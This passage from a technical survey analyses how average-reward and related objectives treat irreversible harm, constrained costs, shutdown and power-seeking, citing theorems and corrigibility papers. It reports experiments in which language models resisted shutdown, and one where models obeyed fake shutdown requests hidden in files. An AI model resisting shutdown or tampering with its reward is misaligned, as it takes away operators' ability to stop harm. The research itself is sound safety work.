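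That permanence makes learning harder. Le and colleagues note that no action in the petrol machine leads from "more than one visit" back to "one visit", so the environment and machine together generally form a multichain MDP. With a flag for harm, the combined MDP is not even weakly communicating, and the usual regret guarantees no longer apply. An agent that doesn't know which action sets the flag may have to take that action to find out.

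Le and colleagues get around this with a simulator. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, the $k$-th with a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$, a permitted error of $1/k$ and a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. These probabilities add up to less than 2, so the algorithm almost surely fails only finitely often and eventually returns only gain-optimal policies, though it cannot detect when it has reached that point.

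Kazemi and colleagues need no simulator because the agent can return their machine to its initial state at any time, in exchange for a penalty. The machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the run makes progress of the required kind. Suppose a signal must eventually stay on forever or stay off forever. Without resets, a machine can become locked into checking for "on" and then never reward a run that settles on "off". With resets, the environment and machine together are communicating if the environment is. For a large enough penalty, every stationary policy with the highest average reward also has the best chance of satisfying the requirement.

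The machine with resets was compared with two earlier methods based on discounting, using 200 combinations of settings per method and task and 10 million training steps for each combination. It had some successful combinations on every task, while the earlier methods, run without restarts, had none on many of the tasks.

Resets are harmless for absolute liveness because a satisfying run may begin with any number of mistakes. They would defeat a "never" rule, because an agent that had done harm could erase the record of it by taking a single penalty, which does not affect the long-run average. A machine that enforces such a rule therefore cannot allow a reset after a violation.

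Even for absolute liveness, the guarantee covers only stationary policies, where the state includes the machine's state. Kazemi and colleagues give the example of an agent that should eventually stay in one place forever. If it stays for one step, resets, stays for two steps, resets, stays for three and so on, it earns the same average reward as if it had never reset, but it does not satisfy the requirement. The resets become rarer over time, like the disasters at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the earlier example.

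### What the flag gets wrong

An action that sets the flag has a gain of 0 whether it does one unit of harm or a million, and whether it does so on the first step or after a billion. The designer has to decide in advance which events are bad enough to set the flag. If the threshold is low, a scratch counts the same as an explosion, and any harm below the threshold still has no effect on the average.

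After the first violation, every later reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so all its actions have the same value. If an accident sets the flag, a gain-optimal agent has no reason to limit the damage or to avoid causing more.

A machine with more states can postpone this problem. It could give a reward of 1 per step while there has been no harm, 1/2 after one violation, 1/4 after two, and so on. But a machine with finitely many states can count only so many violations, and after that another single violation changes nothing. The designer could also subtract 2 from every reward after the first violation instead of setting it to 0. The agent would then still have a reason to work well and to avoid recurring harm, but a second one-off harm would not affect the long-run average, just as the first did not without the flag.

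If every policy has a fixed positive chance of causing harm at each step, the flag cannot be used to rank them. Suppose one policy causes harm with probability 0.001 per step and another with probability 10⁻⁹. The first takes 1,000 steps on average to set the flag, and the second takes a billion. Both almost surely set it eventually, so both have a gain of 0. The same happens if harm is avoidable but the agent's policy is a neural network that gives every action a positive probability.

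Bias optimality restores the ranking here because the two policies have exactly equal gains. If each step up to the violation earns a reward of 1, and we leave out the loss itself, the bias is 1,000 for the first policy and a billion for the second. The flag makes the violation count in the gain when some policy can avoid it, and the bias compares how long the policies last when none can avoid it.

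A flag also doesn't strictly forbid anything, because the loss of all later reward is weighted by the probability that the flag is set. Suppose a new action leads to a reward of 1.002 per step but sets the flag with probability 0.001. Its gain is 0.999 × 1.002, or about 1.001, so the agent prefers it to Careful. A harsher penalty lowers the acceptable probability without bringing it to 0.

Le and colleagues' machine avoids this trade-off by leaving performance out of the reward. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the flag is clear, however well the agent works, so the gain is the probability of never breaking the rule, which is 1 for Careful and 0.999 for the new action. An agent that does nothing also has a gain of 1, so the designer needs a second objective to choose among the policies that obey the rule.

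Kazemi and colleagues study this kind of ordering for absolute liveness, with the requirement first and an ordinary average reward second. In their example, the agent must keep returning to one state forever but earns a reward of 1 per step only in another. If it earns for $k$ steps between visits, its average is $k/(k+2)$. By letting $k$ grow without limit, the agent can meet the requirement and still reach an average of 1, because the share of time it spends away from the rewarding state shrinks to zero. This takes unlimited memory.

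### Limits on average cost and limits at any time

Another approach is to use a constrained MDP, which gives each step a cost for harm, separate from its reward. The agent maximises reward subject to a limit on cost.

A limit on the long-run average cost has the same weakness as the gain. If we count the harm Reckless does as a cost of a million on the first day, its average cost is 0, because a fixed cost divided by a growing number of steps tends to 0. Reckless therefore meets any such limit, even a limit of 0. So does the agent that causes disasters at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever.

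A limit on the expected total cost excludes Reckless if the limit is below a million. But a limit of 1 still permits an action with a one-in-a-million chance of the same harm, because its expected cost is 1.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit. Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, $B$ the budget and $H$ the number of steps. An anytime constraint requires

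$$\Pr\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right] = 1.$$

The running total must stay within the budget at every step of every run with positive probability. This is a safety property, because the first step at which the total exceeds the budget proves the violation.

One of the paper's examples is a car's fuel use, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. Suppose the car starts with a full 50-litre tank, needs 60 litres to reach a station, takes on 40 there, and then uses 20 more. Its net fuel use is 40 litres, which is within the 50-litre budget, but it would have run out of fuel before reaching the station.

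An anytime constraint avoids two of the flag's defects because it accounts for the size of a loss and for later harm. A budget of 999,999 rules out both Reckless and Upgrade. A budget of 3 million allows three losses of 1 million but not a fourth. But like the flag, the constraint has trouble with unavoidable risk, because no policy satisfies it if every policy has some chance, however small, of a loss greater than the budget.

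McMahan and Zhu note that methods for limiting average cost cannot help, because the time-average cost of their policies is always 0 in the settings they consider, which are finite horizons and discounted rewards.

An agent under an anytime constraint has to remember the cost it has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a large reward at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward when that cost was 0, which happens in half of all runs. Without that memory, the agent can never take the reward, because it would risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without this memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state and two steps.

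The natural solution is to add the running total to the state, as was done with the flag. Starting from a total of 0, their method lists every combination of state and total that the agent can reach by actions that are certain to stay within the budget. It then solves the enlarged problem like any other MDP. An action can be safe now and still lead to a state where every further action exceeds the budget, but the planning step finds and avoids these dead ends.

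The method's efficiency depends on how many different totals are possible. If costs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are at most 9,001 possible totals after 1,000 steps. If costs have many digits, the number of totals can double with every step. The method is efficient as long as the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

In general the problem is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because it contains the knapsack problem. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item. Taking it earns the item's value as reward and adds its weight to the cost, and the budget is the knapsack's capacity. With two or more constraints, such as fuel and a limit on damage, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets them all.

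The optimal value can also jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only route needs exactly 50 litres, a tank that holds 49.99 makes the journey impossible. McMahan and Zhu therefore offer an approximation that may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount and still collects at least the optimal reward. It is efficient if individual costs aren't too large. A 1 percent overrun may be acceptable for a spending limit, but not for the capacity of a fuel tank.

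*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later removed the overspending for a single constraint. Its algorithm instead looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can still earn a given reward. It rounds the rewards but leaves the costs exact, so the policy stays strictly within the budget and gives up only a small, adjustable part of the reward. Using deterministic policies loses nothing, since McMahan and Zhu had proved that randomness never helps under an anytime constraint.

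When some risk is unavoidable, a designer could require only that the probability of exceeding the budget be at most, say, one in a million. Relaxing the rule this way makes the computation harder. McMahan notes that finding any deterministic policy that satisfies even one such constraint is NP-hard.

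## Shutdown and irreversible actions under an average-reward objective

An operator who sees an agent causing harm may want to switch it off. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, its incentive to resist shutdown depends on whether anyone will switch it back on.

### Switching an agent off for a while or for good

Suppose the agent is in W, earning 1 per step, and earns 0 while it is off. If nobody ever switches it on again, "off" is a recurrent class with a gain of 0, like B. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent's end can generally be modelled this way, because an agent that maximises expected future reward behaves the same whether it expects no further observations or a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

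Suppose also that the agent can prevent the switch-off for good, at a one-time loss of a million:

| What happens if the agent complies | Gain if it complies | Gain if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Off for 1,000 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Off for a billion steps | 1 | 1 |
| Off for 1,000 steps, with a 1 percent chance that nobody restarts it | 0.99 | 1 |
| Off forever | 0 | 1 |

A pause of any finite length loses a finite amount of reward, so the gain gives the agent no reason to resist it or to cooperate. An algorithm that searches only for a gain-optimal policy could return one that gives up a million units of reward to prevent a ten-step pause. Breaking ties between gain-optimal policies by bias gives the agent a reason to resist. If each step earns a reward of 1, a pause of 1,000 steps lowers the bias by 1,000, and a bias-optimal agent prevents the pause whenever doing so loses less reward than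 that.

Recurring pauses do lower the gain. If the operator pauses the agent for one step in every ten, its gain is 0.9, and permanently ending the pauses would be worth any finite loss. Orseau and Armstrong proposed a way for a learning agent to tolerate repeated interruptions. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises it, the agent should learn a policy that would be asymptotically optimal if the interruptions stopped. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does this under certain conditions on exploration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that Q-learning's estimates do not depend on the policy the agent follows, so interruptions do not distort them.

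Permanent shutdown reduces the agent's gain to 0. Resisting with even a one-in-a-million chance of success raises it to 0.000001, which outweighs any finite loss the attempt causes, including harm to other people.

This assumes that working has a positive gain. If we subtract 2 from every reward for working but leave the reward for being off at 0, the agent earns −1 per step in W and does better by getting itself switched off. Martin and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises discounted reward. This agent avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that if shutdown returns 0, an agent benefits from either preventing or causing it unless its expected future reward is exactly zero.

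### Penalties and payments

A designer might try to deter an agent from resisting shutdown by penalizing resistance. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent shutdown loses the agent at most 99 in discounted reward from the next step on, so an immediate penalty of 100 is enough. Under the average reward, a one-off penalty of any finite size, including the million in the table, has no effect, because the agent incurs it once and then earns 1 per step forever.

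One-off payments for accepting shutdown fail for the same reason, although they can work under discounting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests several such payments on agents trained in small grid worlds. In the method the paper proposes, the agent predicts the discounted reward it would get by rejecting the shutdown signal, using a discount factor of 0.95. It receives that amount whether or not it accepts, plus 8 if it accepts. When the payment was instead a large fixed amount, and no signal came as the agent crossed the shutdown tile, the reward-maximising policy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until one did.

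A reward for being off affects the gain only if it continues for as long as the agent is off. If the reward is 1 per step, the agent in W is indifferent between working and being off. If it is 1.001 per step, the agent would accept any finite loss to get itself switched off.

This is the average-reward version of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate the agent for shutdown with the reward it would otherwise expect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) warns that the agent may still avoid situations where somebody could switch it off, if the compensation only matches the reward it would expect once in such a situation. For example, if the agent could earn 0.9 per step within reach of the switch and 1 elsewhere, it would still have reason to stay away if the compensation were 0.9 per step.

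A penalty for resisting shutdown also works if it lasts, which requires the reward to depend on whether the agent has resisted before. Setting every reward after resistance to 0 only makes resisting as bad as being switched off. For resisting to be worse, the later rewards have to be negative, and then an agent that has resisted once does better by getting itself switched off.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments with an off switch and an action that tampers with the reward by permanently replacing all later rewards with a higher constant. It proves that no single discounted reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in all such environments. Under the average-reward criterion, this tampering raises the gain, so it too is worth any finite loss. The paper proposes ranking several separate rewards in strict order, with safety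 ahead of the task.

### Delay is free too

Suppose a leaking valve causes a loss of 1,000 per step until the agent closes it, and the agent earns 1 per step afterwards. Closing it at once has a gain of 1, and so does closing it after ten years. At every step, the agent can wait once more and still achieve a gain of 1, so no single delay is an error under this criterion. But if it waits at every step, its gain is −1,000.

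As with the slow repairs of B, a stationary policy can be gain-optimal even if it waits a trillion steps on average. But its bias falls by 1,001 for each step of waiting.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example, summarized as "Immortal agents are lazy", in which the agent also gains by waiting. The agent receives only one reward, worth $(k-1)/k$, when it first takes a certain action in cycle $k$. With a known lifetime of $m$ cycles, it does best to act in the last one. As $m$ grows, that cycle comes later and later, and in the limit the agent never acts and earns nothing.

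An agent can also postpone its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, and its definition allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later. If being off has the higher gain, a gain-maximiser can likewise delay shutdown for any finite time, even though an operator who wants to stop ongoing harm needs it to shut down immediately.

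Ignoring finite delays also has an advantage when an action is irreversible, because checking first does not lower the gain. Suppose a million steps of testing would reduce Gamble's chance of permanent breakdown from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A gain-maximiser choosing only between gambling at once and testing first would test first, since this raises the gain from 0.99 to 0.991. If the tests could not change the decision, the gain would be the same with or without them.

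### Counting reward functions

So far, the reward function has been known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what optimal policies do across many possible reward functions in the same environment. They describe each policy by its recurrent state distribution, the long-run weights $d(s)$ in the formula for the gain. When the discount factor reaches 1, they write, "optimal policies ignore transient reward", so only the available distributions matter.

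Their main theorem compares two sets of these distributions. Suppose swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set shares states with the remaining distributions that could be optimal. Then, for most reward functions, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that if there are at least three states in which the agent can stay forever, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one of them.

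Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with the game Pac-Man, where the player ends up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. In the version below, an agent can settle in the off state or in one of two others, X and Y. The rewards per step are 10, 5 and 0, and there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | X | Y | Best place to settle |
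|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | X |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | X |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Y |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Y |

Shutdown is best in two cases, and staying on is best in four. With 999 other states and no two rewards equal, shutdown would be best in one case in a thousand.

"Most reward functions" therefore means most permutations of any given reward function, each counted once, rather than most of the reward functions that designers write. Turner and colleagues say that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. The count becomes a probability if, for example, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, in which case the chance that shutdown is best is one in three.

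In this model, the off state can have any reward, which the agent collects at every step while it is off. Shutdown is usually not the best option because it is one of several, not because its reward is 0. If its reward is fixed at 0 and the other two options' rewards are independently positive or negative with equal probability, shutdown is best only when both are negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

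Turner and colleagues caution that the theorem determines where average-optimal agents end up, but not how they get there. A robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still pass through the middle. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave the off state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters that state.

They also define power as, roughly, the best value an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over reward functions. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 1, a single final state has power 1/2 and a choice between two final states has power 2/3. Seeking power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3 as the discount factor approaches 1.

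The same reasoning covers other irreversible actions. When one of two paths keeps more final outcomes available, most permutations favour it. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that would reduce its options by breaking a vase. If it can still break the vase later, leaving the vase intact for now does not reduce the robot's gain under any reward function.

### Goals learned in training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the count to goals an agent might learn in training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function under which its training behaviour is optimal, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never saw in training.

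Their argument compares the off state with a recurrent state, meaning one to which some policy can keep returning. The reward for the off state counts only once, while a recurrent state can provide its reward many times. The expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state $s$ is

$$V_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s)\right],$$

which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose γ is high enough that $V_\gamma$ exceeds 1, and that a learned goal with non-negative rewards favours shutdown. The off state must then have a higher reward than the recurrent state. If we swap the two rewards, the new goal fits the training data equally well, but now favours returning to the recurrent state over shutting down.

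The required discount factor depends on how often the agent can return to the state. If it can reach the state every tenth step, starting with the tenth, γ has to exceed about 0.93. If it can do so only every thousandth step, the threshold is about 0.9993. If γ exceeds the thresholds for $n$ recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, or nine in ten when $n = 9$.

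Under the average-reward objective, a reward that the agent collects only once has no weight. In this model, every non-negative goal therefore favours avoiding shutdown if the agent is certain to reach a recurrent state with a positive reward, so there is no need to count how many goals do.

### Objections to the count

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these counts are weak evidence of how an actual agent will behave. His best example replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has four states in which the agent can settle, and X and Y are still available, the highest of six different rewards falls in Dreamland in two thirds of the permutations. By the same count that made most agents avoid shutdown, most would now enter Dreamland.

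Thorstad argues that if that prediction is right, the problem has an easy solution. But if a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states. This is a serious objection to relying on that number, which depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. It does not affect the earlier derivation from a reward of 0. If every state in Dreamland gives 0, the gain there is 0 however many states there are, and an agent with a positive gain elsewhere stays out.

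Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had the two values reversed. Listing more crimes adds permutations that favour crime without making the person more likely to commit one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same point against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

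These objections weaken the count as a forecast, but they have less force when a designer has chosen the reward and an algorithm optimises it. A reward of "1 per step for working, 0 when off" favours resisting shutdown without any need to consider permutations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a core of the idea that power is useful for many goals, but grants that in many situations this does not help predict behaviour. According to the paper, the idea is likely to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

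Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at other agents' expense. This distinction matters for arguments about existential risk, but much less for whether an operator can switch off a machine. Thorstad does not dispute that the corollary implies shutdown avoidance.

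*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Under the average reward, this evidence favors shutting down only if the harm would be lasting. Suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing has a 2 percent chance of leading to a reward of −99 per step forever, and otherwise gives 1 per step. The gain from continuing is then 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so the agent shuts down. If the danger is instead a single loss of a trillion, after which the reward returns to 1 per step, the gain from continuing is still 1 and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

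### What trained systems do

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies in finite MDPs, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to other decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to others. They add that training with a reward shapes a network but does not ensure that the network pursues that reward.

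Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. *SurvAIval* (2026) counts any act to prevent, delay or reverse shutdown as self-preservation, whatever the reason, and reports that clearer instructions reduce it at most partly.

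*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool to check whether each request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the second set. Without the verification procedure, Qwen's rate on the same tasks was 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 percent. Some models then also obeyed fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 that were hidden in the files it was reading.

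None of these experiments gave a model an average-reward objective, so they do not test the theorems. The models' explanations also differ from the reasoning of a gain-maximiser. On the first set of tasks, 14.4 percent of the non-compliant responses included the explanation that the work was nearly finished. Finishing one last task adds only a finite reward, which does not change a long-run average. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish a model's actual motive.

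## How different objectives treat the same disasters

The two disasters in the running example are a certain loss of a million on the first day and a 1 percent chance of permanent breakdown. An objective that prevents one can still lead to the other. The table scores the four actions under each main candidate objective. All scores are in reward per step except the biases and the probabilities in the last row, so the discounted value appears as $(1-\gamma)v$ and the total over a fixed horizon appears as an average.

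| Objective | Careful | Reckless | Gamble | Upgrade | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.001 | Upgrade |
| Gain, then bias | 1, then −1 | 1, then −1,000,001 | 0.99, then 9.01 | 1.001, then −1,000,001.001 | Upgrade |
| Blackwell optimality | – | – | – | – | Upgrade |
| Discounting with γ = 0.99, or a horizon of 100 steps | 0.99 | −9,999.01 | 1.08 | −9,999.01 | Gamble |
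| Discounting with γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, or a horizon of 10⁶ steps | 0.999999 | −0.000001 | 0.990009 | 0.000999 | Careful |
| Discounting with γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, or a horizon of 10¹⁰ steps | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9900 | 1.0009 | Upgrade |
| Half discounted reward (γ = 0.999), half gain | 0.9995 | −499.0005 | 0.9945 | −498.9995 | Careful |
| Risk-averse average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.001 | Upgrade |
| Probability of ever falling a million behind a machine that always earns 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | Careful, if the limit is below 0.01 |

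### How much the first day counts

After the first step, each action's expected reward per step equals its gain. Discounting, a fixed horizon and the gain therefore all come down to one formula,

$$\text{score} = w\,r_0 + (1-w)\,g,$$

where $r_0$ is the first reward and $w$ is the weight of the first day. That weight is $1-\gamma$ under discounting, $1/T$ with a horizon of $T$ steps and 0 for the gain.

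Gamble is best if $w$ is above 1/1001, Upgrade if it is below about 10⁻⁹, and Careful in between. The switches come at γ = 1000/1001 and about 1 − 10⁻⁹ with discounting, as found earlier, and at about 1,000 and a billion steps with a fixed horizon. An agent with too little patience chooses Gamble and accepts the trap, because it gives too little weight to the years of breakdown that may follow. With too much patience, it chooses Upgrade and accepts the first-day disaster for an extra thousandth of reward per step.

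The range in which Careful is best covers a factor of a million, but only because of the numbers in the example. If Gamble's reward were 20 million instead of 10, Gamble would beat Careful at any horizon up to two billion steps. Upgrade beats Careful from one billion steps onwards, so no discount factor would make Careful the best action.

A fixed horizon also makes an agent behave differently near the end. Suppose the gamble stays available at every step in W and pays 10 on top of the usual reward. With a horizon of a million steps and no option to upgrade, the best policy is to work carefully until 239 steps remain and then gamble at every step. The machine then has a 91 percent chance of being broken by the end. This is harmless if nobody needs the machine afterwards, but harmful if the designer chose a million steps only to make the calculation finite.

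### Adding discounted and average reward

Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, combine the two standard criteria by maximising

$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma)\,v_\gamma + (1-\lambda)\,g,$$

with λ between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts the discounted total into a reward per step, so that the two parts are on the same scale. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, trace such mixtures back to 1982, when Golabi, Kulkarni and Way used one to manage a statewide road pavement system. Liu and Filar (2001), in *Weighted Markov decision processes with perturbation*, see a rationale for the weighted criterion in every application where people have proposed both of its parts.

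In the running example, the first day's weight is now $\lambda(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.999, Gamble is best if λ is above about 0.999, Upgrade if it is below about 10⁻⁶, and Careful in between. Discounting alone would favour Gamble at this γ, but only by 0.01 in a total of about 999, so putting a weight of a thousandth on the gain is enough to make Careful better. With γ = 0.99, λ has to be below about 0.1 for Gamble to lose. The designer therefore has to choose λ and γ together.

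Here the weighted sum gives the same ranking as discounting with a factor closer to 1, which is 0.9995 for λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. The two rankings differ if a breakdown can end, because adding the gain protects only against permanent traps. Suppose the process returns from B to W with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per step, so that a breakdown lasts a billion steps on average. Gamble and Careful then have the same gain, and the discounted part slightly favours Gamble, so the weighted sum ranks Gamble higher for every positive λ. Discounting at 0.9995 still ranks Careful higher, by about 10.

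### Neither the present nor the future as dictator

The same form comes out of a question in economics, which is how to weigh the interests of present and future generations. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, considers endless streams of utility, one number between 0 and 1 for each generation. The criterion must be able to rank any two streams, and raising one generation's utility must make a stream better. It must also satisfy two axioms:

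1. **No dictatorship of the present.** A criterion is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some generation after which no change to either stream can affect the ranking.
2. **No dictatorship of the future.** A criterion is such a dictatorship if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, no change to the utilities of any finite number of early generations can affect the ranking.

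Discounting violates the first axiom. At γ = 0.999, Gamble leads Careful by 0.01, and rewards after about step 11,500 cannot reverse that lead if they stay between 0 and 1.001. The long-run average violates the second axiom, as Reckless shows.

A sum of the two satisfies both axioms. Chichilnisky also proves a converse for criteria that are continuous and for which the rate of exchange between two generations does not depend on how well off they are. Every such criterion that meets the axioms has the form

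$$\sum_{t} c_t\,u_t + \varphi(u).$$

The weights $c_t$ are positive and have a finite sum. The function $\varphi$ is zero for any stream in which only finitely many generations have positive utility, but it is not zero for every stream. The standard example of $\varphi$ is the long-run average, extended to streams whose average does not converge. The weighted sum above is the special case with $c_t = \lambda(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$.

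The axioms rule out only λ = 0 and λ = 1. With γ = 0.999, a designer who sets λ to 10⁻⁷ gets Upgrade and one who sets it to 0.9995 gets Gamble, though both values satisfy the axioms. So the axioms ensure that the present and the future each have some influence, but that influence can be too small to prevent either disaster. They also do not require equal treatment of individual generations. The weighted sum meets the first condition Jonsson lists, since every improvement counts, but like discounting it fails the second, which rules out favouring early rewards over late ones.

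### A disaster that is always better later

In the running example, a stationary policy is optimal under the weighted sum because the agent decides only once. In general, a stationary policy may not be optimal. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* shows that randomised stationary policies can do better than deterministic ones, that policies which change over time can do better still, and that an optimal policy may not exist.

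A small change to the example produces all of this. Suppose the agent has chosen Careful but can still upgrade from W at any later step, for the same loss of a million. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999, upgrading after $k$ steps in W changes the score, compared with never upgrading, by approximately

$$-500 \times 0.999^k + 0.0005.$$

The first term is the discounted loss, and the second is half of the 0.001 increase in the gain. Upgrading immediately lowers the score by about 500. Upgrading after 13,809 steps or more raises the score, and the increase grows the longer the agent waits. But an agent that never upgrades gets no increase, so no policy is optimal.

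A deterministic stationary policy must either upgrade at once or never upgrade. A stationary policy that upgrades with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per step does better than both, with a change of about +0.00045. Waiting exactly 20,000 steps before upgrading gives +0.000499. The weighted sum selected Careful in the table only because the opportunity to upgrade disappeared after the first day. If the opportunity stays open, every nearly optimal policy eventually causes the loss of a million, or is almost certain to.

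Near-optimal policies have a simple structure. Feinberg and Shwartz report that, for any tolerance, some policy within that tolerance of the best possible score becomes stationary after a certain step. In this example, such a policy has the agent work for a long time and then upgrade. Feinberg and Shwartz consider mixtures of two discount factors more natural and easier to handle, because an optimal policy then always exists in a finite MDP. If we replace the gain with discounted reward at γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, again with equal weight, it is best to upgrade after about 30,000 steps. An optimal policy now exists, but the agent following it still causes the loss.

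Asheim and Ekeland (2014), in *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, find the same difficulty in the Ramsey model, a standard model of how much of its output an economy should save. In that model, postponing the response to the long-run term always raises the discounted term. They add that the criterion is time-inconsistent. An agent that plans to upgrade at step 20,000 will face an immediate loss at full weight when it reaches that step, and will postpone the upgrade again. If it replans at every step, it never upgrades and behaves as if its objective had only the discounted term.

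Asheim and Ekeland study what successive generations do when each anticipates the choices of the next. If the economy starts with little capital, the weight they place on the infinite future has no effect. If it starts with a large stock of a natural resource, that weight may lead them to conserve more of the resource.

A discount rate that declines over time can restore an optimum. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) shows this for a model of a renewable resource, where an optimal path exists if and only if the rate falls to zero. In the upgrade example, suppose the weight of step $k$ in the discounted part is proportional to $1/(k+1)^2$. The agent then becomes more far-sighted about later decisions, and the best time to upgrade is about step two billion.

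### Averages with risk aversion

A designer who worries about Gamble may want an objective that penalises risk. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study the usual choice, which applies an exponential function to the total reward before taking the expectation:

$$J_\theta = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\theta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right)\right].$$

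The objective is risk-averse when θ is negative, because the exponential then gives the most weight to the runs with the lowest totals, and risk-seeking when θ is positive.

Risk aversion does not affect a loss that is certain. An initial loss of $L$ multiplies the expectation by $e^{-\theta L}$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\theta T$ turns this factor into $-L/T$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows. Reckless therefore scores 1, the same as Careful, and Upgrade scores 1.001.

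For Gamble, the expectation is

$$e^{10\theta}\left(0.99\,e^{\theta(T-1)} + 0.01\right).$$

If θ is negative, the first term in the brackets vanishes as $T$ grows. The logarithm then approaches a fixed number, so dividing by $T$ gives a limit of 0, the same score as a machine that is certain to break. With θ = −0.001, Gamble's score is 0.992 over 1,000 steps, 0.461 over 10,000 and 0.046 over 100,000. The limit is 0 however slight the risk aversion, even if the chance of breaking is one in a trillion. For every positive θ, the limit is 1, as if the machine could not break.

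Many designers would reject Gamble anyway, but an objective that treats a one-in-a-trillion risk as a certainty is of little use when no action is entirely safe. If W itself can break permanently at any step, all policies score 0, as they do under the gain.

This objective handles slow repairs better than the gain does. If the process leaves B with probability ε per step, the formula gives Gamble a score of about ε/|θ|, capped at 1. With θ = −0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the score is one millionth, close to the 0 for a permanent breakdown, so it does not jump as the gain does when repair becomes possible. Breakdowns that last less than about 1/|θ| steps on average, here 1,000, do not lower the score.

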